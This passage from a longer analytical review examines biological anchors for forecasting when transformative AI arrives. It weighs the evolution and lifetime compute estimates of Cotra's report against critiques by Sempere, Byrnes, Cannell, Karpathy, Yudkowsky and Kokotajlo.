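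The position of the median is also a judgement. Cotra says she could have moved the whole distribution lower, because she sees fairly simple ways to improve on natural selection. She didn't, partly because 1e41 may be an undercount, and she calls this "an easy fudge". Another of her anchors was also only three orders of magnitude lower. Moving the evolution anchor below it would have been odd, since the evolution anchor is meant for people who think today's training methods are less efficient than the other anchor implies.

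The evolution anchor matters much more in her forecast as a ceiling than as a best guess. She gives only a 10% probability that it describes the minimum computation needed, but about a 90% probability that this much computation or less would be enough with the architectures and algorithms of 2020. The table lists all six anchors from least to most computation, with cumulative weights in the last column.

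| Anchor | Where the estimate starts | Median (FLOP) | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain growing up, with a large allowance for less efficient learning | 1e28 | 5% | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A model somewhat larger than a brain, feedback after about 30 seconds | 1e31 | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3e33 | 10% | 35% |
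| Neural network, medium horizon | The brain-sized model, feedback after about 9 hours | 3e34 | 30% | 65% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The brain-sized model, feedback after about a year | 1e38 | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% | 90% |
| None of these | More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% | 100% |

The "horizon" is how much experience a learner must go through before its performance can be judged. The longer the horizon, the more computation each lesson takes. The times in the table are medians of wide ranges.

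The 90% covers the evolution anchor's whole distribution, half of which lies above 1e41 FLOP. By her weights, the chance that 1e41 FLOP would be enough is therefore at most about 85%. She also assumes that developers would have whatever data and training environments they need.

Her best evidence for the ceiling is how much AI systems had already learned from very little computation. AlphaStar's training used less computation than evolution performed in a second. If training needed as much computation as evolution did, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably like tiny jellyfish. GPT-6 Astra is a more recent and more striking example. Assuming evolution performed 1e25 FLOP/s, the model's training used less computation than evolution did in two minutes. These examples make it hard to believe that training always needs as much computation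 as evolution did, though some ability that no model yet has may still need far more computation than these models used.

Cotra also argues that hardly any expert has thought about a training run of 1e41 FLOP, so few could be confident that it would fail. This casts doubt on the pessimists more than it supports 90% confidence. She would accept a 25% chance that even the evolution anchor is too small, but can't see how anyone would defend 50%.

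Evolution's success is also evidence about its own search, which differs from the one developers ran in 2020. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) reports an objection from Jennifer Lin, another critic of the anchors. She argues that evolution tried a far wider range of brain designs than the architectures of 2020 allow, including brains whose wiring changes during life, and that nobody knows how to specify that range. If the designs that matter lie outside what a developer's methods can reach, more computation won't find them. Cotra allows for a similar problem in her remaining 10%, where gradient descent might get stuck on poor solutions however long it runs. Marius Hobbhahn, by contrast, thinks evolutionary search is so inefficient that he would cut the anchor's weight to 3%.

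### Paying for the world

In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Sempere (2022) objects that animals evolved in a physical world that needed no simulation, whereas a computer rerun of evolution would have to simulate that world as well as the animals' brains. Similarly, a computer training the Go program AlphaGo had to keep track of the board as well as run the network. A rerun of evolution would have to compute everything the animals sense, because how their neurons fire depends on it.

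Sempere agrees that a rerun of evolution would very probably produce something as intelligent as people, so he cares whether the estimate of the computation required is right. But he doesn't know how detailed the simulated world would have to be. The game *Minecraft* needs a home computer of about 5e11 FLOP/s, while a £1.2 billion supercomputer built only to simulate the atmosphere runs at 6e16 FLOP/s.

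A single copy of either world would take very little compute compared with the brains. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running the hardware for a billion years would take about 5e27 FLOP for *Minecraft* and 4e29 for an atmospheric model on an older supercomputer. The larger figure is a few trillionths of the brains' 1e41 FLOP. But evolution needs room for 1e21 worms, and if each had its own copy of *Minecraft*, the worlds would take 50 million times as much compute as the brains.

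If the animals share one world, simulating their surroundings takes much less computation. Using as much computation for the world as for the brains would only double the total. Spread over the Earth's surface of 5e14 square metres, 1e25 FLOP/s would provide one computer able to run *Minecraft* for every 25 square metres. Each of those patches would contain 50 million worms, and the computer could not simulate the grains of soil around all of them, though it seems like plenty for an animal the size of a person. The computation required therefore depends largely on how much detail the smallest animals need, and whether they matter to the result at all.

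Cotra expects the environment to require much less computation than the model learning in it. Elsewhere in her report, she reasons that supplying text, code and images takes almost no computation, and that the game-playing systems of the time used about as much computation as the games they played. This is good evidence about how developers train AI now, and it supports her lower-compute anchors. It is weaker support for the evolution anchor, because rerunning evolution would be very different from training a language model on internet text.

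A defender can answer that training on evolution's scale needn't look much like nature either. It might consist of fairly simple games played for an enormously long time, in which case running the games would take no larger a share of the computation than it does now. Shulman and Bostrom had already argued that a world designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably produce intelligence more efficiently than a close copy of our ancestors' environment.

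That is probably right, but it changes the argument. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours looking for the simplest world that could produce intelligence, and gave up when they realised that any answer would describe what they guessed evolution could have managed with, rather than what it had. The figure of 1e41 is appealing because it seems to be an amount known to have been enough, but evolution had a planet as well as 1e41 operations by neurons. The belief that something that needs much less computation can replace the planet has to come from experience with computers.

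The practical effect depends on how someone uses the anchor. Sempere suggests that most readers should adjust their forecasts by between 0.1% and 10%. Cotra gives the evolution anchor a weight of only 10%, so adding even a few orders of magnitude to it would hardly change the overall estimate. The addition would matter a lot to someone who doubts the other anchors and relies on evolution's total as a guarantee.

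### Cells, genes and atoms

Bodies also process information without neurons. Cotra mentions two omissions of this kind. One is the evolution of whatever came before true neurons. The other is simulating DNA, which for animals with very few neurons might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems.

*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues more broadly that an estimate of evolution's computation shouldn't single out neurons. When a child learns, brain activity directly improves the brain, so it makes sense to count that activity. Evolution improves DNA, and a worm's neurons affect its descendants' DNA only by helping the worm survive and reproduce, which its gut and the soil around it also do. The essay therefore counts atoms. It assumes 1e28 atoms per person, 1e10 people, a factor of 1e6 for other life and the environment, and 1e16 seconds, with one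 operation per atom per second, which gives 1e60 FLOP. (The essay prints 1e70, which Ahuja and Schmidt attribute to a typing error.) Even 1e60 is too low for a real molecular simulation, because each atom's movement depends on the atoms around it.

The estimate of evolution's total computation can rise sharply even without counting computation at the level of atoms. About 5e30 bacteria and other simple cells are alive today. Counting one operation per second for each cell would give 500,000 times as much computation as the worms in Cotra's estimate.

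Shulman and Bostrom's point about electricity answers much of this. An engineer building AI doesn't need to recreate digestion or an immune system, so the computation that went into them doesn't count. The answer is less convincing for genes. Shulman and Bostrom cite the computer scientist Eric Baum, who argues that some progress relevant to AI came before nervous systems, because the way the genome is organised is valuable to an evolutionary search. A genetic algorithm would need something equivalent, which either a programmer would have to design or the search would have to use computation to find.

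A ceiling of 1e60 FLOP is too high to use in any forecast. According to the essay, there is little reason to think developers will ever come near it, since they have working brains to learn from. The essay presents the figure as a reason to be more uncertain about when transformative AI will arrive. That conclusion is reasonable for anyone who trusted 1e41 as a strict limit, but it makes little difference to anyone who expects present methods to succeed with far less compute than that.

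### An estimate from sunlight

Ahuja and Schmidt discuss a proposal by Ege Erdil to use energy to set an upper limit on evolution's total computation, without counting animals. Erdil treats the Earth as a computer that runs on sunlight, with an energy budget of about 4e24 joules a year. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so a fixed energy supply limits how much computation is possible. Erdil starts from a theoretical maximum of 1e47 bit erasures a year. He then reduces this greatly because a FLOP takes many erasures, real systems fall well short of the physical limit, evolution used little of the sunlight, and the Earth is much warmer than he first assumed. He ends up with about 1e36 FLOP a year, or 1e45 over a billion years.

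Ahuja and Schmidt wanted a tighter limit, so they replaced the theoretical minimum with the efficiency of a human. One version divides the brain's energy use by its estimated FLOP/s. The other, which they call the caloric approach, uses the energy in all the food a person eats instead. They assume that people get more computation out of a joule than the Earth does on average, which would make the result an upper bound.

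| Method | Lower bound (FLOP) | Central estimate (FLOP) | Upper bound (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer's principle | 6e35 | 6e41 | 6e46 |
| Caloric approach | 1.8e35 | 1.8e37 | 1.7e40 |
| Brain energy | 1.7e36 | 8.7e37 | 6.1e40 |

On these figures, evolution's total is at most 2e40 or 6e40 FLOP, a little below Cotra's estimate. The central values are more than a thousand times lower than hers. Ahuja and Schmidt suggest a new ceiling of about 2e40 FLOP.

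The figures seem inconsistent with the method, however. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, which at 1e15 FLOP/s gives 5e13 FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, a billion years of sunlight at 4e24 joules a year would allow 2e47 FLOP, about two billion times the paper's central estimate. A single year would allow 2e38, which is within a factor of three of that estimate, and the caloric approach shows the same gap. The calculation may have left out the billion years. If so, the method gives a ceiling of 1e46 to 1e47 FLOP, far looser than Cotra's 1e41. The two ceilings would be compatible, since reaching 1e41 FLOP needs only one two-millionth of that sunlight to have powered nervous systems as efficient as ours.

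Ahuja and Schmidt themselves say that the approach of converting sunlight into FLOP "might be fundamentally flawed". Simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself. Sunlight limits how much computation nervous systems can have done, but a computer that had to simulate them and their environment could therefore need more than that.

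## The view that one lifetime of learning is the right comparison

Evolution's total computation is a useful guide only if training an AI resembles evolution, and some researchers think it is more like the learning a person does in one lifetime. Evolution changes a species' genes over many generations, while an animal learns using the brain those genes built. A forecaster who uses one human lifetime as the guide starts from 1e24 FLOP instead of 1e41.

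### Two levels of learning

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, argues that one lifetime of learning is the right comparison. He acknowledges that in both training and evolution, one algorithm edits another. When a developer trains a program to play Pac-Man, a learning algorithm repeatedly edits the algorithm that takes in the screen image and chooses moves. Natural selection similarly edits the brain's algorithm through the genome. This similarity is the basis for the view he rejects, that gradient descent will discover artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, much as evolution discovered the human brain.

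Byrnes expects people to design the learning algorithm themselves, so he compares the genome to the code programmers write, and training to the learning done in one lifetime.

| In nature | If training is like evolution | If training is like a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Engineers writing and revising code |
| The genome | The model's parameters | The code for training and running the model |
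| Learning within a life | What the finished model works out while in use | Training |
| An adult's thoughts and actions | The finished model's output | The trained model's output |

Precedent supports his view. Engineers who wanted to fly studied birds and aerodynamics and built prototypes, rather than breeding generations of machines and keeping the best fliers. People also wrote all the well-known learning algorithms. In AlphaStar's training, which combined many methods, an automated search chose at most the values of a few settings.

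Byrnes also argues more generally that automated search works best for algorithms that need little compute to run but are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms instead rest on a few simple principles and can take a supercomputer weeks to run. A search that copied evolution would have to let each candidate algorithm learn about the world from scratch, then change the algorithm slightly and start again. If each attempt took months, the search would yield only enough information to adjust some settings, and the programmers would probably lose patience and fix the algorithm themselves.

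Quintin Pope's *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023) makes a related argument against using human history to predict a sudden leap in AI's abilities. Pope assumes that a brain adjusts itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, which gives about 1.2 billion adjustments for every round of natural selection. In most species, what an animal has learned dies with it. Human culture preserves some of it. If only one ten-thousandth survives, culture still accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. (This treats one adjustment of a brain as equal to one round of selection, which is a guess.)

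AI developers put most of their computation into one large run, rather than starting billions of learners and throwing away what each one learned. Pope doubts that all the tuning behind GPT-4 used as much computation as its final training did. His conclusion that evolution should play no part in forecasts of how fast AI will develop goes further than his evidence. He gives good reasons not to expect a leap like the one culture produced, but a developer who lacked a good learning algorithm might still need to spend a great deal of computation searching for one.

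Byrnes himself points out the main weakness in his case, which is that gradient descent might produce a model that already knows a great deal when training ends and can then keep learning on its own. He thought GPT-3 did part of this, but doubted that such a model could achieve much unless its parameters kept changing while it worked. AI agents now complete long computer tasks with fixed parameters, so this possibility deserves more weight than he gave it.

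### What fits in a genome

The size of the genome supports Byrnes's comparison with code. Human DNA has roughly 3 billion base pairs, and each takes two bits to record because it has four possible values. The genome therefore fits in about 750 megabytes, or 6e9 bits, a figure Cotra also uses. A brain has at least 1e14 synapses. Listing which of 100 billion neurons each synapse connects to would take about 37 bits per synapse, or nearly 4e15 bits in total, roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

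So genes can't specify an adult brain connection by connection. Byrnes concludes that people learn nearly everything they know during their lives. He later added a correction saying that the number of synapses is a poor measure of stored information, since a hundred trillion synapses in a perfectly regular grid would store none. He still thinks his conclusion holds, even on very cautious assumptions.

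A small genome can still give a baby a large advantage in learning. Cotra suggests that babies may be born with some sense of what faces look like, how languages are structured and how objects move, and may expect objects to have edges. None of this need take up much of the genome. Similarly, a few lines of code can make an image-recognition network treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears in a picture, so the network has less to learn from examples.

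Genes can also influence what an animal learns without supplying the knowledge. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* proposes that evolution built many specific cost functions into the brain. A cost function measures the error that learning is meant to reduce, and different ones might lead different parts of the cortex to learn what the animal needs. Byrnes holds a similar view. He divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers the learning, for example by calculating rewards.

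You can't tell from the size of a genome how hard it would be to rediscover what it contains. Mice have about as much DNA as people. Cotra considered training a model with about a tenth of the computing power of a mouse's brain (1e11 FLOP per second) and only 7.5e8 parameters, one for each byte of the mouse's genome. With an hour of experience per parameter, this would take 1e11 × 3,600 × 7.5e8 = 2.7e23 FLOP, which she priced at about $2.25 million. She reasoned that if that were enough, someone would already have built a model that could learn a complex new game in minutes. Nobody had done so by 2020, despite various attempts.

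The genome argument therefore supports Byrnes's view of where a person's knowledge comes from, but it doesn't show that the code engineers write today is as good a starting point as a baby's genes. If that code is worse, training will take more computation than a childhood does.

### One lifetime, multiplied by a thousand

Cotra bases her lifetime anchor on the 1e24 FLOP a human brain performs while growing up, but she sets the median about a thousand times higher, a factor she calls somewhat arbitrary.

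Part of the reason is that AI systems need much more experience than people. GPT-3's training text would take about 100 lifetimes to read at human speed. AlphaStar needed the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes of play, and OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, needed 200. Training a larger model also takes both more computation per second of experience and more seconds of experience.

Cotra also cites a brief comparison of human technology with its natural counterparts, in which the human version typically cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. Finally, developers may need computation to reproduce what babies inherit, whether they work out how to build it in or let the model learn it.

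Even after this adjustment, she gives the anchor a weight of only 5%. It would be right only if a model much smaller than a brain were enough, or if a large model could learn from far fewer examples than existing trends suggested, and she considers both unlikely. She also doubts that companies would have missed the opportunity to train such a model. AlphaStar's training cost about $1 million, and many companies could have afforded to spend $30 million to $1 billion on a model that would transform the economy.

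Because of this last argument, she cut the low end of every anchor's distribution, including about 30% of this one. The cuts help explain why the final median is about 1e28 FLOP, when a thousand lifetimes come to 1e27.

Byrnes replied in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021). He assumes for the sake of argument, though he says he doesn't exactly believe it, that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm very different from today's neural networks, and that people will eventually discover and understand it. In that case, the amount of data that neural networks need is irrelevant. The companies' failure to build transformative AI is no evidence against the anchor either, because they couldn't run an algorithm that nobody had discovered.

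Byrnes also thinks that part of Cotra's thousandfold increase double-counts the inefficiency of machines compared with brains. Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s is already an estimate of how much arithmetic a machine needs to do to match a brain. Byrnes calculates that a computer might use 200 kilowatts to do that much arithmetic, while a brain runs on about 20 watts. Carlsmith's estimate thus includes a large penalty for using machines, so Byrnes sees no reason to add another.

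Byrnes expects a well-written program to need much less computation than the brain. Some small circuits of neurons, for example, produce a steady rhythm by passing activity around a loop. Simulating 30 such neurons and all their connections takes far more computation than calculating a sine wave, which might serve the same purpose in a program. This argument is persuasive for circuits whose purpose is known, but it is harder to say how much computation such shortcuts would save in the cortex, where nobody knows the algorithm.

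One reader of Byrnes's arguments put his guess at 10 to 100 lifetime-length runs to find the right settings, or 1e25 to 1e26 FLOP in total. The reader estimated this would give about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2035, with Cotra's other assumptions unchanged. In his reply to Cotra, Byrnes suggests as few as one or two full-length runs might be enough, along with many smaller experiments. He believes OpenAI trained the full GPT-3 only once, with settings it had worked out on smaller models.

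A machine doesn't need 30 years to get 30 years of experience. Byrnes estimated from AlphaStar's training that a run of 1e24 FLOP would take about 140 days if the algorithm could be spread across as many chips as AlphaStar's was. The cluster in Nvidia's 2026 test performs that much computation in a day. At the price per FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4's training, the run would cost about $1 million.

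Computation is therefore no longer much of an obstacle in Byrnes's scenario, but someone still has to find the algorithm. He thinks it plausible that widely used systems could follow within ten years of that discovery, though we can't tell from the lifetime figure when it will happen.

### Ranking brains and machines together

In 2022 Jacob Cannell, who had argued since 2015 that the brain is a general-purpose learning machine, extended the lifetime comparison to other animals. In his model, the ability of a brain or neural network is roughly proportional to the total computation it performs while learning, within one life or one training run. This total is P = C × T, where C is the number of operations per step and T is the number of learning steps. The model covers only systems with efficient designs and enough memory and data for their size.

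To estimate P for an animal, he multiplies its number of synapses by 100 signals a second and by the number of seconds it takes to mature. A honeybee has about 1e9 synapses and matures in about 1e6 seconds, which gives 1e17 operations. He compares eight brains or parts of brains with nine AI systems, and the table shows twelve of these 17.

| Brain or AI system | Computation while learning (operations) |
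|---|---|
| *C. elegans* (worm) | 1e11 |
| DQN (learns Atari video games) | 4e15 |
| Honeybee | 1e17 |
| AlexNet (recognises images) | 5e17 |
| Lizard | 1e19 |
| AlphaGo (plays Go) | 5e20 |
| Cat | 2e21 |
| Raven | 2e22 |
| VPT (plays *Minecraft*) | 5e22 |
| GPT-3 | 3e23 |
| Language areas of the human brain | 1e24 |
| Whole human brain | 1e25 |

Cannell thinks this order largely matches the order of ability. His figure for people is ten times Cotra's because he puts the brain's speed at about 1e16 operations a second. He projected the growth of training compute forward and expected AI to match ravens between 2016 and 2024 and people between 2026 and 2032. He put the probability of AGI by 2032 at about 75%, allowing for the chance that chips would stop improving, the human brain would turn out to have some special design, or companies would prefer narrower systems.

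He doesn't claim that computation alone produces intelligence. The computers that mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum between 2018 and 2022 performed the equivalent of about 5e28 operations, 5,000 times his figure for a human life, without learning anything. He accepts that AGI may need new algorithms, but he thinks they will come quickly once many research teams can afford training runs that use as much computation as a human life.

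Some of Cannell's rankings are hard to defend. He first claimed that VPT played *Minecraft* as well as expert humans, but withdrew the claim when Rohin Shah, an organiser of a *Minecraft* contest for AI, objected. Shah also ranked VPT well below a cat, because he thought VPT might only have memorised the strategies people use most often, in a world much less varied than the real one. Cannell replied that many housecats see little beyond one house, and he doubted that a cat wired into *Minecraft* could learn to make diamond tools. Their disagreement is hard to settle without a task that both VPT and a cat can attempt.

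A cat's brainstem also supplies instinctive movements for walking and jumping, and P leaves out the evolution that produced them. Cannell replies that a genome holds only as much information as a very small brain. That is reasonable for people and ravens, but he concedes that evolution contributes far more than learning does in the smallest brains. The bottom of the ranking therefore compares machines that learned their skills with animals that inherited most of theirs.

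Where the AI systems rank relative to the animals depends on how one counts a brain's operations. Cannell assumes 100 signals a second for each synapse, which is close to the maximum, although neurons fire much less often on average. Using Carlsmith's average firing rates instead would lower the estimate for every brain in the table by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The animals would stay in the same order, but GPT-3 would move above the human brain.

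Cannell argues that Cotra's neural-network anchors would have given wrong predictions for existing systems. He says her formula implies that machine vision should have been far below primate level, yet by 2022 machines were classifying images about as well as people. One reader thought this could be strong evidence for earlier dates but wanted to see the full calculation. Vision may also be a favourable case for Cannell's argument, because a network can get feedback almost immediately on whether it has labelled an image correctly.

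### Runs larger than a lifetime

OpenAI used about 2.1e25 FLOP to train GPT-4, roughly 20 times the lifetime figure, and the largest runs have since come close to 1e27. The resulting models can write software and do olympiad mathematics, but they haven't changed the world economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. One lifetime of computation was therefore not enough with the methods developers used. This holds even at the top of Carlsmith's range, 1e26 FLOP for a lifetime, because Grok 4's training used five times that.

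The thousandfold version has not been ruled out. Cotra assumed that better methods would halve the lifetime anchor's requirement every 3.5 years. Starting from a median of 1e28 FLOP in 2020, that gives about 3e27 in 2026, three times the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra. The absence of transformative AI so far is evidence against the lower part of her range, but developers have not yet reached the middle. If a model trained with about 1e28 FLOP transforms the economy, the lifetime anchor, which she trusted least, will have given the closest estimate of the compute required.

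GPT-4's training run also passed Cannell's figure for a human brain at least three years before the start of his 2026–2032 window. This counts against his forecast less than it seems to, because he expected software to lag behind hardware and treated the figure as uncertain by about a factor of ten. But he also thought that projects with several orders of magnitude more computation than a brain would be unlikely to fail for lack of computation. Astra's run was about two orders of magnitude above his figure. If models trained with 1e28 or 1e29 FLOP still lacked general abilities that people have, his model would be hard to defend.

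These runs are weaker evidence about Byrnes's scenario, which requires a different algorithm. A summary of his revised series, *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, reports that he still does not regard today's language models as AGI. He thinks benchmarks and "book smarts" hide large gaps in the models' ability to plan and carry out long projects on their own. If larger models closed those gaps without a new kind of learning algorithm, he would be wrong about what was missing.

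### Pretraining as a substitute for evolution

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy takes a view between the two comparisons. Developers usually train a language model first to predict a huge amount of text, a stage called pretraining, and then train it further on particular tasks. In a post that MarketNews reproduces, Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution". A neural network with billions of parameters needs a good starting point, and nobody is going to rerun evolution to provide one, but internet documents contain enough information to set those parameters to useful values. The later stages, in which the model learns from rewards, look more like learning within a lifetime.

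In his essay *Animals vs Ghosts* (1 October 2025), quoted in *The man who summoned ghosts*, Karpathy describes language models as "ghosts" rather than animals and suggests that they may be to animals what planes are to birds. If so, they could be useful without learning as animals do, and neither the compute of one lifetime nor that of evolution would be a close guide to the compute needed to train them.

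The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel challenged the comparison with evolution when he spoke to Karpathy later that month. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary, *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Patel pointed out that evolution had to fit everything into about 3 gigabytes of DNA. This figure describes the same genome as Cotra's 750 megabytes but counts a full byte for each base pair. Patel thinks evolution therefore passes on a way of learning, whereas pretraining also supplies knowledge. Karpathy agreed that DNA contains learning algorithms, in a remarkably compressed form, but said that developers want something useful and pretrained models are what they know how to build.

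Patel's distinction matters for how much additional computation can achieve. If pretraining mostly supplies knowledge, developers may still lack the learning algorithm that evolution found, as Byrnes believes. If pretraining also teaches a model how to learn, it could replace much more of what evolution did.

Karpathy's view plausibly explains why training takes more computation than a childhood. A developer has to use computation to produce the starting point that a baby inherits. The view doesn't include an estimate of how much, because nobody knows how much of what evolution supplied can be learned from documents. It also doesn't imply short timelines. Willison (2025) reports that Karpathy expects it to take a decade to build AI agents that someone could employ much like an intern.

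## The view that biology gives no timetable

Yudkowsky (2021) argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that no biological quantity, including the speed of a brain and evolution's total computation, is a guide to when advanced AI will arrive. The essay is an imaginary conversation in which he argues with Moravec in 1988, a stranger on the internet in about 2006, and Open Philanthropy in 2020. He thinks they all made the same mistake of assuming that machines will need about as much of some resource as biology did.

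### What the date depends on

Let H be the computing power available in a given year, K what people know by then about minds and algorithms, and R(K) the computing power that AGI requires at that level of knowledge. AGI becomes possible in the first year when H is at least R(K). H rises over time and R(K) falls as knowledge grows, so the two should cross eventually. Forecasters can graph H, but they can't say when the lines will cross because they have no good measure of K and know almost nothing about R. Biology provides only an estimate of what evolution needed. Evolution's methods were very unlike an engineer's, so that estimate isn't the value of R at any level of human knowledge.

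The imaginary Moravec replies that hardware improves so fast that an error of three orders of magnitude would move his date by only about ten years. That is a fair defence if the error is no larger than that. But the biological totals range from 1e24 to 1e41 FLOP, a span of 17 orders of magnitude, and forecasters don't know enough about methods to choose between them.

Yudkowsky also compares computation with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict AGI for the year engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. People see that this is absurd because they know how differently brains and chips use energy. They know much less about how each uses computation, so comparing them by computation seems more reliable than it is.

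The parallel with energy is imperfect, because a program depends more directly on computation. Two chips that do the same arithmetic get the same answer even if one uses more energy, while too little arithmetic can prevent a program from getting the answer at all. One reader of the essay also objected that the computing power used in AI has grown by many orders of magnitude and the human labour by only a few, so forecasters should pay most attention to computing power. This is a good reason to track computing power, but it doesn't make a brain's computation the right threshold.

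Yudkowsky is confident that a mind as capable as a person's could run on less computation than a brain uses. Most neurons can fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do many things in parallel that a chip could do one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse often fails. Brains also use about half a million times the minimum energy physically required for their computation, and he expects their algorithms to be wasteful too. The energy argument is weaker than the speed argument because it shows that the cells are wasteful but only suggests that the algorithms are.

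### Old forecasts and new methods

Moravec had expected human-level AI in about 2010, when supercomputers would match his estimate of the brain's computing speed. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not appear. His forecast left out the computation needed for training, which looks like an oversight only in hindsight, because most AI programs in 1988 had no large training phase. Even in 2007, the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged the output of 107 models, where a developer today would train one larger model. Yudkowsky says nobody at the time had a standard way to turn much more computation into better results.

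He thinks the stranger of 2006 made nearly the same mistake as Moravec with a different quantity. The stranger added up evolution's computation, got a figure somewhere above 1e40 operations, and concluded that AGI was far off. He argues that repeating evolution is the method for people who have no idea how to design a mind, so anything they learn will reduce the computation needed. By his reckoning, gradient descent has already lowered the requirement by ten orders of magnitude from evolution's total, towards the computation of one brain. He offers this sliding scale to people who insist on using biology, but doesn't think it gives dates, because nobody can predict when the next discovery will come.

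Cotra's model allows for better methods by assuming that the computation needed for a given task halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky objects that this rate implies researchers in 2006 could have matched the AI of 2021 with about fifty times as much computation. They couldn't have, because they didn't yet know how to train deep networks. Cotra also considered breakthroughs that make a previously impossible task feasible, so the objection applies mainly to her assumption of a steady rate.

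In 2021 he expected that the exact design of GPT-3, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Developers have since built models much more capable than GPT-4, but they also changed their methods, for example by training models on rewards and letting them work longer on each question, so his guess has not been strictly tested.

Writers disagree about whether those changes amount to the new kind of method he had in mind. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argues that they don't, and that progress has mostly followed the growth of computation. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) replies that the extra time spent on each question is such a shift. It cites an estimate that GPT-5's training used little more than twice as much computation as GPT-4's, whereas earlier generations had differed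 by a factor of about 100. By the same estimate, GPT-4.5's training used at least five times as much computation as GPT-4's. This lends Alexander's view some support, because developers still wanted larger training runs despite finding another way to use computation.

Yudkowsky also cites "Platt's law", a half-joking rule that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's median, in the early 2050s, fits it. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky (2021) answers that past forecasts don't follow the rule closely, and that people who accept Cotra's analysis have reached medians from under 15 years to 40 years away. He also argues that if AGI arrives between 2025 and 2040, Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 was impressive, given that most people then thought AGI was nowhere close. That weakens the charge that such forecasts never work, although a forecast can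 come close for the wrong reasons.

Yudkowsky still didn't expect a long wait. He declined to name a year but admitted that he acted like someone whose median was well before 2050. According to Alexander's earlier essay *Biological Anchors* (2022), Yudkowsky had given the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. Yudkowsky also denies that general uncertainty should push anyone towards later dates. A forecast with a median 50,000 years away implies about 99% confidence that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years, even though it may look humble.

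### Engines and bird muscle

*Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (Kokotajlo, 2021) argues that biology can help predict when a technology will arrive. It uses the example of aircraft, which are usually cited to show engineers ignoring biology because their wings don't flap. Kokotajlo suspected that an engine's power-to-weight ratio was the key to flight, and had an assistant collect figures for historical engines. The ratio improved over the decades, and powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscles.

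The data are rough. The assistant couldn't find figures for many engines, and for steam engines often had only the weight of the whole locomotive. The figure for birds comes from one species. Kokotajlo thinks even an error of a factor of two in that figure would make little difference.

The physics of flight explains why the ratio matters and why it isn't enough. Ignoring losses in the propeller, the power needed for level flight is

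power = weight × speed ÷ (lift ÷ drag).

At 15 metres per second, an aircraft whose lift is five times its drag needs about 29 watts per kilogram of total weight. If better wings raise the lift to ten times the drag, it needs half as much. The power required therefore depends on how much the designer knows, just as R depends on K. Human flight also never strictly required matching birds' power per kilogram. In 1979 a cyclist pedalled a very light aircraft across the English Channel, although human muscle, by Kokotajlo's estimate, produces about a tenth as much power per kilogram as a bird's.

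A forecaster in 1900 who compared engines with bird muscle could have learned that engines were nearly good enough for flight, and that weak engines would soon no longer explain failed attempts. The comparison wouldn't have shown how to shape a wing or steer. According to *Brains, Planes, Blimps, and Algorithms*, the Wright brothers learned this by studying birds, developing simple models of lift, and testing their ideas in wind tunnels and gliders. Kokotajlo accepts that this work determined who flew first, but thinks the decade in which it happened depended on engines.

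The forecaster would also have had to pick the right quantity. Birds use energy far more efficiently than aircraft do, and someone who expected flight only once engineers matched that efficiency would have predicted it much too late. Kokotajlo guessed the right quantity before he saw the engine data, but he already knew when flight had succeeded.

He trusts the key quantity because having plenty of it makes the design problem easier. With engines 100 times as powerful for their weight, even a crude craft with a rotor at each end could fly. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine still wouldn't, but inventors would have many more workable designs to find. Similarly, a developer with ten times as much computation may need fewer insights about the brain.

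Kokotajlo uses the same reasoning against people who think AI must be far away because the brain is complex, efficient and poorly understood. He argues that evolution would have produced a brain like that even if a simple network ten times larger worked just as well, because a larger brain needs more food and is harder to give birth to. He says a sceptic should name a property of the brain, argue that AI needs it, and explain why developers with enough computation won't soon find it. He thinks the best candidate for such a property is the ability to learn from few examples.

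Kokotajlo calls flight weak evidence that one human lifetime of computation is a useful milestone, and wants someone to check other inventions with natural counterparts. The milestone is also much harder to measure than an engine, because engineers could weigh an engine and a muscle and compare their power in the same units, whereas estimates of a brain's speed span four orders of magnitude. The optimist in his essay expects the remaining details to take "a few years" once a network matches a brain in size and training time. By Cotra's estimate of the computation in a lifetime, GPT-4 had passed that total by 2023. But Kokotajlo deliberately left "size" and "training time" undefined, so nobody can say exactly when those years began.

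### Bounds instead of dates

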